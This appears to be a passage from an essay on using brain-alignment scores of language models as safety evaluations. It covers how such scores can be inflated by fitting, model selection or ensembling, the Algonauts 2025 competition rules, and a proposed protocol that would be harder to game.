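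In one experiment, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Cloos and colleagues checked whether a simple classifier could tell from the optimised numbers which task a monkey was doing. With CKA, and with linear regression that had no penalty or held-out data, similarity came close to its maximum of 1, but the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. Even ridge regression tested on held-out conditions could give a high score without the task information being present in the same way as in the recordings.

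Data can score highly on CKA and linear regression while reproducing only the largest patterns of variation in the recordings. Smaller patterns may contain the information that the animal needs for its task. Another measure, angular Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections when matching the data, and it captured the smaller patterns earlier. But no single threshold marked a good result. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 might be good for one dataset, while another required more than 0.8.

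These random numbers were adjusted directly to the recordings used for scoring, which is much easier than predicting hidden responses to a new story. The experiment therefore shows that a high score can guarantee little, but it doesn't show how easily a company could cheat on a well-designed test.

### Selecting models by score

A company might train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the highest brain score. None of the versions would have learned from brain recordings, but the choice would still favour whatever raises the score.

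One such property may be general ability. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 600 language and vision models with human brain activity. Among the language models, brain alignment correlated with performance at 0.89. Judging from the reported p-value, only about 35 of the models were language models, and a correlation across very different models is weak evidence about differences between the best ones. But if the relationship holds among a company's candidate models, choosing the one with the highest brain-alignment score would mostly mean choosing the most capable. Mineault and colleagues prefer safety methods that don't greatly increase capability, and selecting models by this score could fail that criterion.

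Selection also works poorly when very different models get similar scores. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) tested this by using an artificial network in place of the brain, so that the right answer was known. Networks with quite different designs had overlapping scores across almost all layers. The image-recognition network AlexNet also predicted real brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A high score was therefore not enough to identify even the basic design of the system that produced the data.

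Vision research also gives a reason not to use brain scores in place of behavioural tests. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* covers 80 models and 69 neural and behavioural measures of similarity to people. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Most of the behavioural measures concern how people see objects, which should be much more closely related to activity in the visual cortex than honesty is to activity in the language network.

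### What makes the score harder to game?

The cost of brain recordings gives some protection against developers training for the score. A developer can write thousands of practice questions for an ordinary test in a day, but collecting six hours of recordings requires a person to spend six hours in a scanner. This deters small research groups more than large AI companies, which could easily pay for their own recordings. Companies can also start with the free public collections, and most papers reuse the same few.

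Testing on new listeners prevents a model from learning one person's peculiarities, but it gives less protection than it seems. Paris and Finn found that the directions that predict one person's brain activity also predict other people's well, so a developer who has trained on public recordings already knows much of what will predict a new listener's brain activity.

Unseen material is a better safeguard, especially if it differs from the public stories, because it can expose a model that has learned only the public recordings. Gifford and colleagues' baseline model for Algonauts 2025, a competition to predict brain responses to films, had an average correlation of 0.20 on new episodes of a familiar television series but 0.09 on unfamiliar kinds of film.

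The freely fitted readout weakens all these safeguards. Analysts fit a new regression for every model, so a model can score well if its activations contain useful information anywhere. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a stricter approach. Researchers first identify the kind of mapping that can predict one animal's neural responses from another's, then use the same kind between the model and the brain, in both directions.

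Predicting the model from the brain would address the problem of the 1,568 unconstrained dimensions, because a model would lose points for activity with no counterpart in the recordings. But current recordings may be too limited for this, since Paris and Finn needed only about 20 directions to predict all the podcast electrodes. Even a model that matched the patients' brains well would contain a lot of activity that these electrodes can't predict.

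### The Algonauts 2025 challenge

Algonauts 2025 is a good example of how to withhold test data. Gifford and colleagues gave participants about 65 hours of films and fMRI recordings from each of four people. Most of this came from the first six seasons of *Friends*. The competition then had two phases:

| | Model building | Model selection |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 1 week |
| Test material | Season 7 of *Friends*, about 10 hours | Unfamiliar films, about 2 hours |
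| Brain responses to the test material | Withheld | Withheld |
| Submissions | Unlimited | At most 10 |

The organisers revealed the unfamiliar films only at the start of the final week and chose the winner solely by results on those films. Each participant could use only one account. The three best teams had to publish their code.

These rules made it hard to win by memorising the test or by submitting hundreds of guesses, but the final ranking is weak evidence of which model was most like the brain. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), whose own team came fourth, report in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* that the top teams all used existing vision, sound and language models to extract features from the films, rather than training their own, and concentrated on combining them.

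The scores also ranged only from 0.215 for the winner to 0.199 for sixth place. The top teams used quite different designs, and the fourth-placed system had only convolutions and linear layers. Scotti and Tripathy conclude that ensembling (averaging the predictions of many models) decided the order. The second-placed team averaged 20 models and the third-placed team 100. The fourth-placed team would have come second if it had had one more hour to finish its submission.

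If a safety evaluator used a similar competition, a company could improve its rank by averaging more predictions, without changing its language model. To prevent this, evaluators would have to fit the readout themselves and use the same method for every model.

Algonauts also used the same four people for training and testing, so it didn't test prediction in new people. After the competition, the organisers planned to keep the hidden recordings as a public benchmark with unlimited submissions. This is useful for research, but repeated submissions weaken the protection that hiding the data provides. Anyone who submits two versions and keeps the better one learns something about the hidden data, and after thousands of submissions the best version may fit that test unusually well.

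### A protocol that would be harder to game

An independent evaluator could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. Record new people listening to new stories written after the model's training ended, and keep both the stories and recordings secret. Play some stories twice to each person, because Maier and colleagues found that noise ceilings from comparisons between people are often too low.
2. Fix the layers, amount of preceding text, regression, brain regions and statistical tests before seeing the model. Average over a set range of layers instead of reporting the best one.
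3. Get access to the weights of the version that the company will release, and check that it produces the same output as the public service.
4. Hold out whole stories for testing. Require the activations to improve on position, word rate, sound and fixed word vectors, and to beat the same activations shifted in time.
5. Predict the brain from the model and the model from the brain. Compare both results with those between pairs of people, as Feather and colleagues propose.
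6. Remove the directions that predict the brain and measure how the model's output changes. Compare this with removing the same number of other directions.
7. Score each version once, tell the company only whether it passed, and replace the recordings after a fixed number of tests.

Step 6 would reveal the extra units described above, because removing units that the rest of the model does not use leaves the output unchanged. It would also show whether the directions that produce the score affect conduct. If removing them made a model less honest, while removing other directions did not, that would be much better evidence than a correlation between scores and honesty.

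The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the results. Jia's L-PACT multiplies them:

G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ

Each term is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The four g terms are the main tests, c shows whether the match survives the strict controls, and ρ shows whether it replicates. One failure makes the product zero, so a company can't make up for a failed control with a high raw score. But strict tests also reject some real matches. If a model with a real match had an independent 80% chance of passing each of six tests, it would pass all of them only 26% of the time. Evaluators should therefore first try the protocol on artificial recordings that contain a known signal of realistic strength.

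A further test could measure how well a model can be used to control brain activity, as well as predict it. The evaluator would use the model to choose new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses, then play them to people in a scanner. Vision research suggests that control is a separate requirement from prediction. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that predict visual neurons well can still differ greatly in how well the images they generate control those neurons. Developers would find it hard to prepare for such a test, but it would require new recordings for every model.

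These safeguards protect the score as a measure of brain alignment. To use it as a test of conduct, evaluators would also have to show that it predicts conduct across many models. If the true correlation were as weak as the overall one in Shah and colleagues' study (−0.255), they would need about 118 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it. For a correlation of −0.441, they would need about 38. Because many models are variants of the same few designs, evaluators would need more models than these figures suggest. They would then have to check whether the brain score still predicts honesty or refusal of harmful requests after accounting for model size, general ability and ordinary conduct test results.
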